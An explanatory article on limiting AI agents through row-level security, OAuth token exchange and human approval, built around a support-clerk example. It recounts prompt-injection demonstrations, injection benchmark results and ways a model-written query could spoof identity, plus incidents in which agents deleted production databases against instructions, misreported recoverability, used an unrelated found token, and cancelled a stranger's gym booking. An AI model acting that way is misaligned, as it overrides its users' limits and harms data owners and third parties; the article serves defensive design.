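# Human approval, user-level permissions and short-lived credentials for AI tools that act on data and APIs

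## Whose authority an AI tool uses

User-level permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval are controls on what an AI agent can do with data and other software. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out actions over several steps. The model itself only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, which gives the name of a function, such as a database query or a refund, and its arguments. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then writes another call or an answer for the end user, the person the agent is working for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts both looking up an address and deleting one as tool calls. It cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting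 models to software, with a growing share of tools that act on things rather than look them up.

The services behind these tools require a credential (a password, key or token), and two checks depend on it. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, already made this distinction. A clerk who types the right password has been authenticated, but she might not be authorized to open the payroll file.

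Agents widen the gap between the two. As Surapani and colleagues point out, the person who asked, the model that picked the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A service can verify which agent is calling without being able to identify the user it is acting for. The program often uses an application credential, which is a key or account that belongs to the application and carries the same broad rights regardless of who is using the application.

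That habit conflicts with least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's ideas. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in the wording reproduced on the web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. This is because a program cannot misuse a privilege it doesn't have, whatever goes wrong inside it.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of a program that runs with more rights than its user has. Hardy calls it a nearly true story and dates the events to about 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers.

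Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a special right, the "home files license", to write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. When the compiler asked to open the file, the operating system allowed it because of the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

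Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some users had legitimate access there. It could check for the billing file by name and refuse to write to it, but then somebody would have to edit the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody added the license.

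Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user and authority from its license, but no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both names an object and grants access to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file cannot name it as the output file.

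*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) boils the case down to a definition that works for any software. Take a user U, a deputy D, and a privilege (o, r), where o is an object and r is a right over it. There is a confused deputy when

1. U does not hold (o, r),
2. D does hold it,
3. U sends D a request, and
4. as a consequence of the request, D exercises (o, r).

At Tymshare, o was the billing file and r was the right to write to it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an equivalent example for agents, in which an employee asks to see everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it also handles administrative work. If the agent runs the query, all four conditions hold. This can happen in response to an ordinary question, without anyone tricking the agent.

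### Ana and order 4417

Ana is a support clerk at an online shop with 60,000 customers. She is responsible for 1,200 of them, and the shop's application shows her only those customers. The shop then adds an AI assistant. To save time, its developers connect the assistant through the database account that the application already uses, which can read and delete every customer's record.

Ana asks the assistant to refund order 4417 and delete a duplicate record for one customer. The assistant reads the customer's messages to find the details. One message contains a planted request for other people's addresses. This is prompt injection, which is text planted in material the assistant reads to steer it away from what the user asked.

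If the assistant complies, it is a confused deputy, even though Ana did nothing wrong. She has no right to read the other 58,800 customers' records, the assistant's account does, and the lookup followed from a request she sent. The conditions also hold if U is whoever planted the text. That person has no right to any other customer's address, including those among Ana's own 1,200. Limiting the assistant to Ana's rights would remove the first mismatch. The second would remain, but it would cover 1,200 customers instead of 60,000.

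### The argument for limits outside the model

The argument against relying on an assistant to ignore planted text is that agents sometimes make calls their users do not want, and no training or instruction yet prevents this reliably. What such a call can do depends on the credential behind it. If this is right, whoever chooses the credential also determines the most damage an unwanted call can do.

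In July 2025 SaaStr, which runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding service Replit. According to UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, the agent ran a destructive command against the live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The command deleted records for about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, and the agent then wrongly reported that they couldn't be recovered. No attacker was involved. The slides attribute the problem to the agent's credentials, which still allowed the changes it had been told not to make.

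Planted text can also steer an AI tool. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis that closely resembles Ana's case. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains planted instructions. The assistant is using an account that bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about who may see which rows. It follows the instructions and copies private data into a field that the attacker can read. Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), states that no customer had reported such a leak. It also says that the company had wrapped query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers to catch dangerous content, and that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it.

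The premise about training and instructions is the most likely to go out of date, so recent measurements matter. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of seven models on 100 simulated tasks. In each task, text planted in a tool's output was meant to make the model issue a specific call unrelated to the user's request. The attacking software had up to 320 tries per task. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted the first 150 tries in 87 tasks and all 320 in 66. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the figures were 34 and 10. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted all 320 tries in one task.

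The test conditions were harsh, because the researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. The calls they tried to trigger were also harmless, so a model was less likely to refuse. A stranger writing to Ana's shop would be unlikely to get 320 tries with feedback on each. The test still bears on the premise, which is about what the model can do unaided.

People can also write prompt injections that work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the target action and its final reply gave no sign of it, so a user in Ana's position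 would have seen a normal answer. The organisers treat the rates as an upper bound because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Even so, a low rate can become a substantial risk over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% for 200 attempts at a 0.5% success rate.

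Newer models only partly solve the problem. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to take destructive actions. Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack within 150 tries when the attacker was one of the weaker Gemini models; its score fell to 87 only when the attacker was Argon itself. Attackers can therefore benefit from better models too. Progress is also uneven. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, and GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, at 26.3% against 8.4%. Price matters too, because a shop may well pick a cheap model for routine support. In a test of 27 models, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) found that the cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized action in about 60% of trials on average, and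 the flagships in about 19%.

Some people think prompt injection is a permanent problem. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent that by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it processes everything in its prompt as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends safeguards that contain no language model and restrict what the system can do. The case for such restrictions holds even if he is wrong about the future, because models fail too often today to risk 60,000 customer records on the assumption that they won't.

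The credential's rights matter more when nothing between the model and the database examines each call. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents, namely LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools a model gets, but none checks by default whether this user may use the particular values in a call, such as the amount or the receiving account. In a demonstration with simulated payments, he gave LangChain a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it. A gate he built, which used a list of approved accounts that the model could not alter, refused the same call. Developers can add such checks themselves, and the audit did not cover what Stripe's servers do internally. If developers add no check, the credential's rights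 are the only remaining limit.

The damage an AI agent can do depends on every credential it can reach, so giving it a narrow one achieves little if a broad one is in a nearby file. In April 2026, a coding agent was working in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, when it ran into a credential that did not match (AI Incident Database, 2026). It searched the code, found a token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the production database and the backups with one request. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

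Another objection is that an agent can do harm within its user's own permissions. In *AI Agents Security*, Ayende argues for treating an agent as an outsider with exactly the access of the user it represents, so that any damage falls on that user. A reader replied that the agent could still do things its user could do but never would, such as buying gift cards for a stranger. Ayende accepted this and distinguished risk to the user from risk to the system, explaining that a telephone scam is a problem for a bank if it fools a teller, but not if it fools someone's grandmother. Ana is closer to the teller, because the addresses she could expose belong to her 1,200 customers. Even with only her permissions, the assistant could also refund the wrong order or delete the wrong record.

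Companies that sell agents seem to have reached a similar view. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found none that relied on the model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Sixteen let people set boundaries on what the agent can reach, and 15 ask for approval while it runs. This is evidence of what vendors consider necessary, but not of how well these controls work.

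In Ana's shop, the assistant should not decide whose data it may touch, what rights it has and for how long, or whether a particular refund or deletion goes ahead. The database can limit it to the data of her 1,200 customers. A token issued for the task can permit a refund and expire soon afterwards. Software can hold each call until Ana approves or rejects it.

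## Limiting the agent to the rows its user may see

Ana may see only her own 1,200 customers. Her shop could put that rule in the assistant's prompt, in the application code that builds database queries, or in the database itself. The choice matters most when the model writes its own queries.

A rule in the prompt is an instruction such as "only look up customers assigned to Ana". The model will usually follow it, but if planted text or a mistake leads the model to query everyone's records, the database will run the query because it doesn't receive the prompt.

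Most web applications enforce such rules in their code. When Ana opens her customer list, the code takes her staff number, say 17, from her login session. It then runs a prepared query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE clerk_id = 17;
```

The condition after WHERE keeps out the other 58,800 rows, as long as every query passes through code that adds it. *Row Level Security*, in the manual for MikroORM, a library that connects applications to databases, points out that a forgotten filter or a hand-written query can expose other people's data. An agent that writes SQL constantly produces hand-written queries. Oracle (2026), in a technical brief on database security for agents, adds that agents can look up a database's structure and query it directly, bypassing the application's checks.

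Developers can avoid the problem by giving the model fixed functions instead of letting it write SQL. One function might fetch an order by its number, and each function adds Ana's staff number from her login. This design is sound as long as the model cannot supply the staff number itself. Oracle objects that fixed functions make agents less useful for analysis and can require many trips to the database. Oracle sells the alternative, but its objection is fair, because developers are unlikely to have written a function in advance for a question like "which of my customers have returned the same item twice since March?"

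If the model writes SQL, the database is the one place that every query must pass through. EDB's *Application users vs. Row Level Security* (2016) describes a rule there as working like a WHERE condition that the database adds automatically. MikroORM recommends keeping the application's filters as well, so that a mistake in one layer doesn't expose everything.

### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

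PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has had row-level security since 2016. Its ordinary privileges cover whole tables or columns, so an account that can read the customer table can read all 60,000 rows. Row-level security adds a test for each row.

The table's owner first turns on row security for that table. Ordinary reads and changes then need a policy that allows them. If the owner has not written a policy, other accounts cannot see or change any rows, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*.

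A policy's USING clause is an expression that PostgreSQL checks for each existing row, silently skipping any row for which it is not true. In the manual's example, a user called Alice tries to change the administrator's name and gets the reply "UPDATE 0", which means that the command changed no rows. PostgreSQL evaluates the USING clause before any conditions or functions in the user's query, apart from functions marked as leakproof. If the user's functions ran first, one could copy out a row's contents before the policy removed the row.

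The WITH CHECK clause tests the row that an insertion or update would produce, and PostgreSQL returns an error if the row fails. A policy without this clause uses its USING expression to test both existing and new rows. WITH CHECK can also restrict values. In the PostgreSQL manual's example, users can change the shell on their own account, but only to one of five approved shells.

A table can have several policies. They are permissive by default, and a row needs to pass only one of them. If the owner marks a policy as restrictive, a row must pass it as well as at least one permissive policy.

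Superusers and accounts with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass these row-level policies. Table owners normally bypass them too, but can set an option that applies the policies to them. The TRUNCATE command, which empties a whole table, also ignores the policies, so an agent's account should not have the right to use it. Bytebase, a vendor of database tools, warns that developers often test their policies while logged in as the owner or a superuser, and conclude that the policies work when PostgreSQL never applied them.

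### A policy for Ana

The shop's application account owns the customer table, so it would bypass any policy. The assistant therefore needs a separate account, here called `assistant`, that owns nothing. The shop grants it the right to read, update and delete customers and then adds a policy:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_customers ON customers TO assistant
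  USING (clerk_id =
    nullif(current_setting('app.clerk_id', true), '')::int);
```

The column `clerk_id` holds the staff number of the clerk responsible for each customer. The application sets `app.clerk_id` to the staff number of the clerk using the assistant. If that setting is missing or empty, the expression compares `clerk_id` with null. That comparison is never true, so the assistant gets no rows.

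These are the results for three commands:

| Account | Count all customers | Delete another clerk's customer | Reassign Ana's customer to another clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application account, which bypasses the policy | 60,000 | 1 row deleted | 1 row changed |
| `assistant`, with Ana's number set | 1,200 | 0 rows deleted | Error |
| `assistant`, with no number set | 0 | 0 rows deleted | 0 rows changed |

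The reassignment causes an error because Ana's customer passes the USING test but the changed row would fail WITH CHECK.

Silent filtering can mislead a model. If Ana asks how many customers the shop has, the assistant will count 1,200 and may report that as the total. If she asks about another clerk's customer, it may tell her that no such person exists. The tool's results should therefore include a note that they cover only Ana's customers. Silent filtering can also make a PostgreSQL backup incomplete, so PostgreSQL has a setting that raises an error whenever a policy would filter a query.

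Each table needs its own policy. The orders table, which holds order 4417, might have no column for the clerk. Its policy could allow an order only if the order's customer appears in the results of `SELECT id FROM customers`. PostgreSQL runs policy expressions with the rights of the account making the query, so the policy on customers would also filter this inner query. Ana's assistant would then see only her customers' orders.

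The PostgreSQL manual describes a weakness in policies that look things up in other tables. Suppose a supervisor moves a customer from Ana to another clerk and, in the same transaction (a group of commands that take effect together), adds a confidential note to that customer's order. Before the transaction finishes, the assistant tries to read the order and lock it for editing. PostgreSQL makes it wait for the transaction to finish, then fetches the order with the new note. But it checks the policy against the customer table as it stood when the assistant's query began, when the customer was still Ana's, so the assistant can read the note. The manual suggests locking the looked-up rows as well, or, after changing someone's access, waiting for running transactions to end before adding new secrets.

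### Getting Ana's identity to the database

The examples in PostgreSQL's manual identify the user by database account. EDB notes that most web applications don't work that way. They keep their own list of users and run every query through one shared account, partly because of connection pooling. A pooler is a program that keeps a small number of database connections open and lends them to many users in turn. A shared connection doesn't tell the database which user is behind a query, as PlanetScale, a database hosting company, explains of the pooler PgBouncer. The application has to supply that information:

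1. Ana logs in, and the application verifies who she is and keeps her staff number in its own session data.
2. She asks a question, and the model writes a query.
3. The application borrows a connection, begins a transaction and sets `app.clerk_id` to 17.
4. It runs the model's query, ends the transaction and returns the connection to the pool.

The application must set the staff number again in every transaction. PostgreSQL's *SET* describes two commands for this. A plain SET lasts until the connection closes, while SET LOCAL lasts only until the current transaction ends. When a pooler reuses a connection, a value from a plain SET can still be in place for the next person. Citus Data's *PgBouncer Connection Pooler for Postgres Now Supports More Session Vars* (2024) gives an example in which two clients choose different formats for time intervals, and one client's change also changes the format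 for the other. If the setting were a staff number, another clerk's assistant could query the database as Ana. PgBouncer marks plain SET as "Never" compatible with lending connections one transaction at a time.

SET LOCAL also fails safely. If a developer forgets to begin a transaction, PostgreSQL gives a warning and the command has no other effect, so Ana's policy returns no rows. Talpa reported in *set_config with is_local parameter true escapes transaction boundaries* that after the transaction the setting reads as an empty string instead of a null value. This can cause problems in a policy, but the `nullif` in Ana's policy treats the two values alike.

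Keeping the model from changing the number is harder. EDB warns that the method "collapses" once users can run any SQL they like on the connection, and an agent that writes SQL can do that. Planted text could lead it to set another clerk's number before running its query, and the policy would then apply that clerk's permissions. Blocking the word SET in the model's queries isn't enough, because PostgreSQL's `set_config` function does the same thing from inside an ordinary query.

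Giving each clerk a database role doesn't fix this by itself. In a common arrangement, the shared account switches to Ana's role before running her query and switches back afterwards. In *Proposal*, a December 2024 message to PostgreSQL's developers, Hanson pointed out that anyone who can run arbitrary SQL can switch back early and then become any other user the shared account can become. He proposed a way to lock the role. In the discussion that followed, Robert Haas said he would accept a switch that only a new connection could undo. That would be safe, but a pooler could not reuse the connection for someone else.

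EDB's remedy is to sign the user's identity. Trusted code computes a signature from the user's name, the time and a secret, and the policy accepts the name only if the signature is valid. The model can still write any name into the setting, but it can't produce a matching signature because its account can't read the secret. It might copy a signed value it finds elsewhere, so EDB suggests making values expire and tying each one to a particular connection. EDB presents its code as a proof of concept by someone who is not a cryptographer. A shop could also open a separate connection for each clerk under her own database login. The model would then have no broader account to return to, although the shop would lose much of the benefit of connection pooling.

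### The Supabase demonstration

The policies have no effect if the agent connects with an account that bypasses them. The coding assistant did this in the demonstration Willison described, which used Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. According to Pomerium, a security vendor, the customer's account could only create its own tickets and messages, and the human support agent's role could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The assistant had the least restricted account in the system, yet it read text that came from the customer's account, which was the most restricted.

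Supabase replied that its server for AI tools does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced". It added that such a server may run with higher privileges, and did in this case. Both statements are true, but row-level security does not restrict the server when it runs under an exempt account.

Supabase's main advice was to connect agents to test databases or anonymised copies instead of live data. It also offered a read-only mode, a way to confine an agent to one project, and switches to turn off groups of tools. Read-only mode would have stopped the assistant from writing private data back into the ticket, but not from reading that data and revealing it some other way. Supabase still considered prompt injection the main concern in that mode.

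Ana's shop can't follow the advice about live data, because its assistant exists to refund real orders. In the same reply, Supabase announced two plans that are more relevant to the shop: a server that uses the customer's existing row rules, and access tokens limited to particular tools and data.

### Oracle Deep Data Security

Oracle took a different approach to the identity problem in 2026 with Deep Data Security, a feature of Oracle AI Database 26ai. The application attaches two tokens to each request, as Oracle's *End-User Security Context* describes, instead of writing the user's identity into a setting that SQL can change. One token identifies the end user, and the other proves that the application may use the database. The database checks that a trusted identity service signed the tokens, that they were meant for this database, and that neither has expired. They typically last about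 an hour.

If the tokens pass, the database replaces the connection's rights with the end user's. The shared account needs little more than the right to connect and to present a user's identity. This removes the weakness that Hanson described, because a query that got around the limits on Ana's rights would gain almost nothing from the shared account's. When the application releases the connection, the database detaches her identity from it.

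The rules, which Oracle calls data grants, can cover single values as well as rows. In one of Oracle's examples, a manager may update the salaries of his two direct reports but not his own, and may update his own phone number but not theirs. PostgreSQL's ordinary column privileges can't express this, because they apply to a column in every row. By default, Oracle's database returns a null for any value the user may not see. A model could misread the null as meaning that an employee has no salary on record, so Oracle provides a function that distinguishes a hidden value from a missing one.

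Oracle says applications cannot bypass the mechanism because a session requires a valid user token, a valid application token and the database credentials. That is true only of connections that use the mechanism, and Oracle lets customers exempt an older application so that it keeps working while they protect new agents. An agent that found the older application's password could use that application's full access, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file. Companies that adopt the feature gradually will have such passwords for some time.

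### Search indexes, caches and totals

A database policy protects only the rows in its own tables, but text from those rows often ends up elsewhere, such as in a search index. Assistants commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If Ana's shop uses its application account to build an index of all customer emails and stores it with a separate search service, the index will contain text from all 60,000 customers, and no PostgreSQL policy will apply to it.

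It is better for the shop to restrict the search itself than to search the whole index and then discard passages about other clerks' customers. Discarding them is safe if the software does it before the model reads anything, but most of Ana's searches would return nothing, even when her own customers' emails contained the answer. She has 2% of the customers, so if relevant passages are spread evenly, the chance that none of the ten best matches is about her customers is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Oracle restricts the search by storing the passages in its database and applying the data grants as it searches. A separate index can do the same if it records which clerk each passage belongs to, but the shop must update that record whenever a customer moves to another clerk. Until it does, Ana's assistant can still read about a customer she no longer serves.

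A cache can bypass the rules because it returns stored answers without querying the database. Suppose the shop caches answers to common questions to save money. Ana asks how many of her customers are waiting for a refund, and the software stores the answer under the text of her question. When her colleague Ben asks a question with the same wording, he gets Ana's figure. The software should store the answer under both the user and the question, and delete it when the user's permissions change. Clerks can safely share answers that don't depend on who is asking, such as the shop's returns policy.

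A total can reveal data about rows a user may not see if it is computed with broader rights than the user has. Under Ana's policy, a total covers only her own 1,200 customers, so it reveals nothing new. But in PostgreSQL, a view is a saved query that other people can use like a table, and Bytebase warns that a view created by a privileged account runs with that account's rights. Suppose such a view shows that Ana and Ben together refunded $9,400 this week. Ana can see that her own customers received $3,100, so Ben's received $6,300. If Ben made only one refund, she now knows how much one of his customers got back.

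The leak is larger when the model can choose the query's conditions. It could query the total spending of all 60,000 customers, then the total for all except one, and subtract to get the spending of the customer left out. A rule against totals for small groups wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are large. The shop would have to write the query in advance, so that the model can read the result but not change what the total includes.

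PostgreSQL's documentation also warns that integrity checks ignore row policies, because they have to consider every row. If each customer's email address must be unique, a user who tries to add a customer with an address from a hidden row will get an error, which reveals that this person is already a customer. This may not matter much at a shop, but at a clinic it could reveal that someone is a patient.

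### Services that never check who owns what

Ana's shop can protect its own database, but agents also call services run by other companies. In August 2026 ABC News reported on an Australian man, identified only as Andrew, who had asked his assistant to book gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use websites, calendars and other services. According to Information Age, it got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months in advance. When Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, it removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He asked it to restore the other customer, but it replied that it couldn't.

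The booking service had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). This makes the booking service, rather than the agent, the confused deputy, so limiting the agent to Andrew's own login wouldn't have helped.

A row policy in the gym's database could have stopped the cancellation, as long as the service passed on each member's verified identity. With a USING clause that matched the booking's owner to the current member, the cancellation would have deleted zero rows. An ownership rule would not have stopped the early bookings, because a member owns the bookings he makes for himself. To block those, the gym would have needed something like a WITH CHECK clause that limited how far ahead the class could be.

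Information Age also reported that many people doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the publication that the latest models from leading laboratories would usually refuse to do such a thing. Neither point much affects the lesson about the booking service, because if the check was missing, a member with some technical skill could have sent the same request without an agent.

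The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), responded by advising people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to avoid giving them broad access. But booking a gym class looks low-risk, and the user could not easily have known that the service checked so little. ASD's advice to service providers, which included scanning their software for vulnerabilities, addresses the cause more directly.

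### Whether the user's permissions are the right limit

The argument for giving an agent its user's exact permissions is largely practical. The shop has already decided which customers Ana may see and keeps that list up to date. If the assistant uses the same list, nobody has to define separate rights for it, and Ana can't use it to see anything she couldn't see already. The weakness is that her permissions cover her whole job, which may be more than the assistant needs for its one task.

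An agent with its user's permissions can see every record the user may see, including records the task doesn't need, which are exposed unnecessarily. If the task needs records the user may not see, the agent can't finish it.

For Ana's request, T is the customer behind order 4417 and the two records that duplicate each other. That is at most three of her 1,200 customers. Access to the rest doesn't help with the request, but it could let planted text expose more than 1,190 other customers. The gap between what the user could access and what the task needed was even wider in the Supabase demonstration. The user was a developer, and developers often have full access to the databases they build, so an agent with exactly that developer's permissions could have leaked just as much. The task was only to list support tickets. The support role would have been enough for that, and it couldn't read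 the sensitive tables.

The shop could narrow access further by adding a restrictive PostgreSQL policy that allows only the customers involved in the current task. A row must pass both policies, so the assistant would see only records that are in both U and T. This works when something other than the model determines T, such as the ticket that Ana has open on her screen. If the model chooses the customers, planted text can influence the choice. Narrowing also doesn't help with every task. For example, the assistant has to look at all 1,200 of Ana's customers to find out which ones have complained twice.

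Other tasks need more data than the user may see. Oracle gives the example of a marketing manager who needs a product's total sales but must not see individual orders. Oracle uses a role that can read the orders but is off by default. The application switches the role on for a single summary query, then returns to the manager's own rights. Only trusted application code can switch it on, which prevents SQL written by the model from doing so. The model receives the total but never the orders, although the subtraction problem still applies if the manager can vary what the total covers.

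Oracle also describes an agent that combines a sales representative's customer data with pricing rules that only the agent may read. This adds the agent's own rights to the user's, and it is riskier than the sales total because the database cannot stop the model from repeating the pricing rules once it has read them. A representative could ask for the rules, or for enough sample prices to work them out. If the rules are confidential, it is safer to have a function calculate the price and return only the result, so that the model never reads the rules. The representative could still collect sample prices, but the application could limit how many quotes one person may request.

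## Giving an agent a token to act for a user

Row rules limit what the assistant can read and change in the shop's own database, but refunds go through a separate service, which calls a payment company to return the money. Before it refunds order 4417, the refund service must verify that the request comes from the assistant, that the assistant is working for Ana, and that she is allowed to refund this order.

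If the shop gave the assistant Ana's password, the assistant could do everything she can do wherever she can log in, and the shop couldn't cut it off without locking her out too. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, replaces the password with an access token. The assistant attaches this token to each request, and the issuer can restrict the token to certain actions and a certain period.

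### The roles in OAuth

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of someone who lets an online calendar read her itinerary from an airline. OAuth divides the work among four roles:

| Role | What it does | For the traveller | For Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Grants access | The traveller | Ana |
| Client | Requests access | The calendar | The assistant's software |
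| Authorization server | Checks who the user is and issues tokens | The airline's login service | The shop's login service |
| Resource server | Accepts tokens and provides the data or action | The airline's booking service | The refund service |

"Client" here means a program, not one of the shop's customers. Ana also matches her role less closely than the traveller does, because the orders belong to the shop. The login service should therefore ask for her approval and also apply the shop's rules about what access she may hand over.

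Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how an agent gets its token. Their document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs. The process has four steps:

1. The assistant's software sends Ana's browser to the login service.
2. Ana logs in there and approves the access that the assistant has requested.
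3. The login service sends a temporary code back to the assistant's software through her browser.
4. The software proves its own identity and trades the code for an access token.

The assistant never receives Ana's password. Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never have access to the token, because planted text could lead the model to reveal it. The surrounding software attaches the token after the model writes its tool call.

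### Delegation, impersonation and acting as itself

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, distinguish delegation from impersonation. Under impersonation, the token identifies only Ana, and the refund service can't tell the assistant from her. Under delegation, the token identifies both of them. An application can also act as itself, with a token that identifies no user. The choice affects what the shop can find out if somebody later disputes the refund:

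| Arrangement | User in the token | Agent in the token | Entry in the refund log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Ana | None | Ana refunded order 4417 |
| Delegation | Ana | The assistant | The assistant refunded order 4417 for Ana |
| Acting as itself | None | The assistant | The assistant refunded order 4417 |

Under impersonation, Ana could get the blame for a refund she never asked for. Delegation also lets the refund service set a lower limit for the assistant than for Ana, and the shop can block the assistant while she keeps working. Having the assistant act as itself suits a nightly job with no user, such as adding up the day's refunds. If it handled Ana's requests that way, it could become a confused deputy, because the refund service would check only the assistant's own broad rights.

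As Kasselman and colleagues point out, an ordinary OAuth token can identify both the user, in the `sub` field, and the agent's software, in `client_id`. They require services to consider both when deciding whether to allow a request. A service that reads only `sub` treats the agent as the user. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, goes too far in arguing that unmodified OAuth forces developers to replay the user's token or rely on broad, permanent keys.

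### Exchanging tokens for Ana's refund

When Ana logged in this morning, the shop's application received a token that covers all her work. The assistant's software should not send that token to the refund service, because it permits far more than one refund. RFC 8693 defines a way to trade it for a narrower one, called token exchange. The assistant's software sends the login service a request with these fields:

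| Field | Value for Ana's refund | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Token exchange | States what kind of request this is |
| `subject_token` | The token from Ana's login | Identifies the person the request is for |
| `subject_token_type` | Access token | Tells the server how to check that token |
| `actor_token` | The assistant's own token | Identifies who will use the new token |
| `actor_token_type` | JWT, a common format for signed tokens | Tells the server how to check that token |
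| `audience` | `refund-service` | Names the service that will receive the new token |
| `scope` | `refunds:create` | Lists the kinds of action requested |

The software can give the service's address in a field called `resource` instead of its name in `audience`. It can also ask for a particular type of token. If it doesn't, the server chooses the type.

The login service checks both tokens. Ana's token may contain a field called `may_act`, which lists who is allowed to act for her, and the service can refuse the exchange if the assistant isn't listed. The assistant's software should also authenticate itself when it makes the request. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone who had stolen a token could exchange it for others.

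If the server agrees, it returns a new token. Decoded, the token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" },
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `sub` is the subject (Ana) and `act` is the actor (the assistant). The audience, `aud`, is the one service that should accept the token. The expiry time, `exp`, is in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 12:05 UTC on 5 December 2026. If the server issued the token at noon, its reply would also give a lifetime of 300 seconds. The reply would normally not include a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens.

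The refund service checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time and the audience. It then has to look up order 4417 and decide whether Ana may refund it, because the token contains nothing about whose orders she handles.

Developers can easily end up with impersonation by accident. The actor token is optional, and an exchange without one cannot produce delegation. Even when the request includes one, the server decides whether the new token identifies both parties. The shop should therefore inspect the tokens its login service issues instead of assuming they match the request.

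The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Ana logs out at 12:01, the refund token normally keeps working until 12:05, unless the shop has built a way to cancel it. This is one reason to keep such tokens short-lived.

### Combining three limits

The previous section compared the records Ana may see, U, with the records her task needs, T. The same idea applies to actions. Let U be everything Ana may do, A everything the shop ever allows the assistant to do, and T everything this task requires. The assistant's effective rights, E, should be the intersection of all three:

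E = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose Ana is allowed to refund up to €200 on her own customers' orders. The shop allows the assistant to refund up to €50 on any order, and this task requires a €30 refund on order 4417.

| Requested refund | In U (Ana) | In A (assistant) | In T (task) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 on order 4417 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| €80 on order 4417 | Yes | No | No | Refused |
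| €30 on another order from Ana's customers | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
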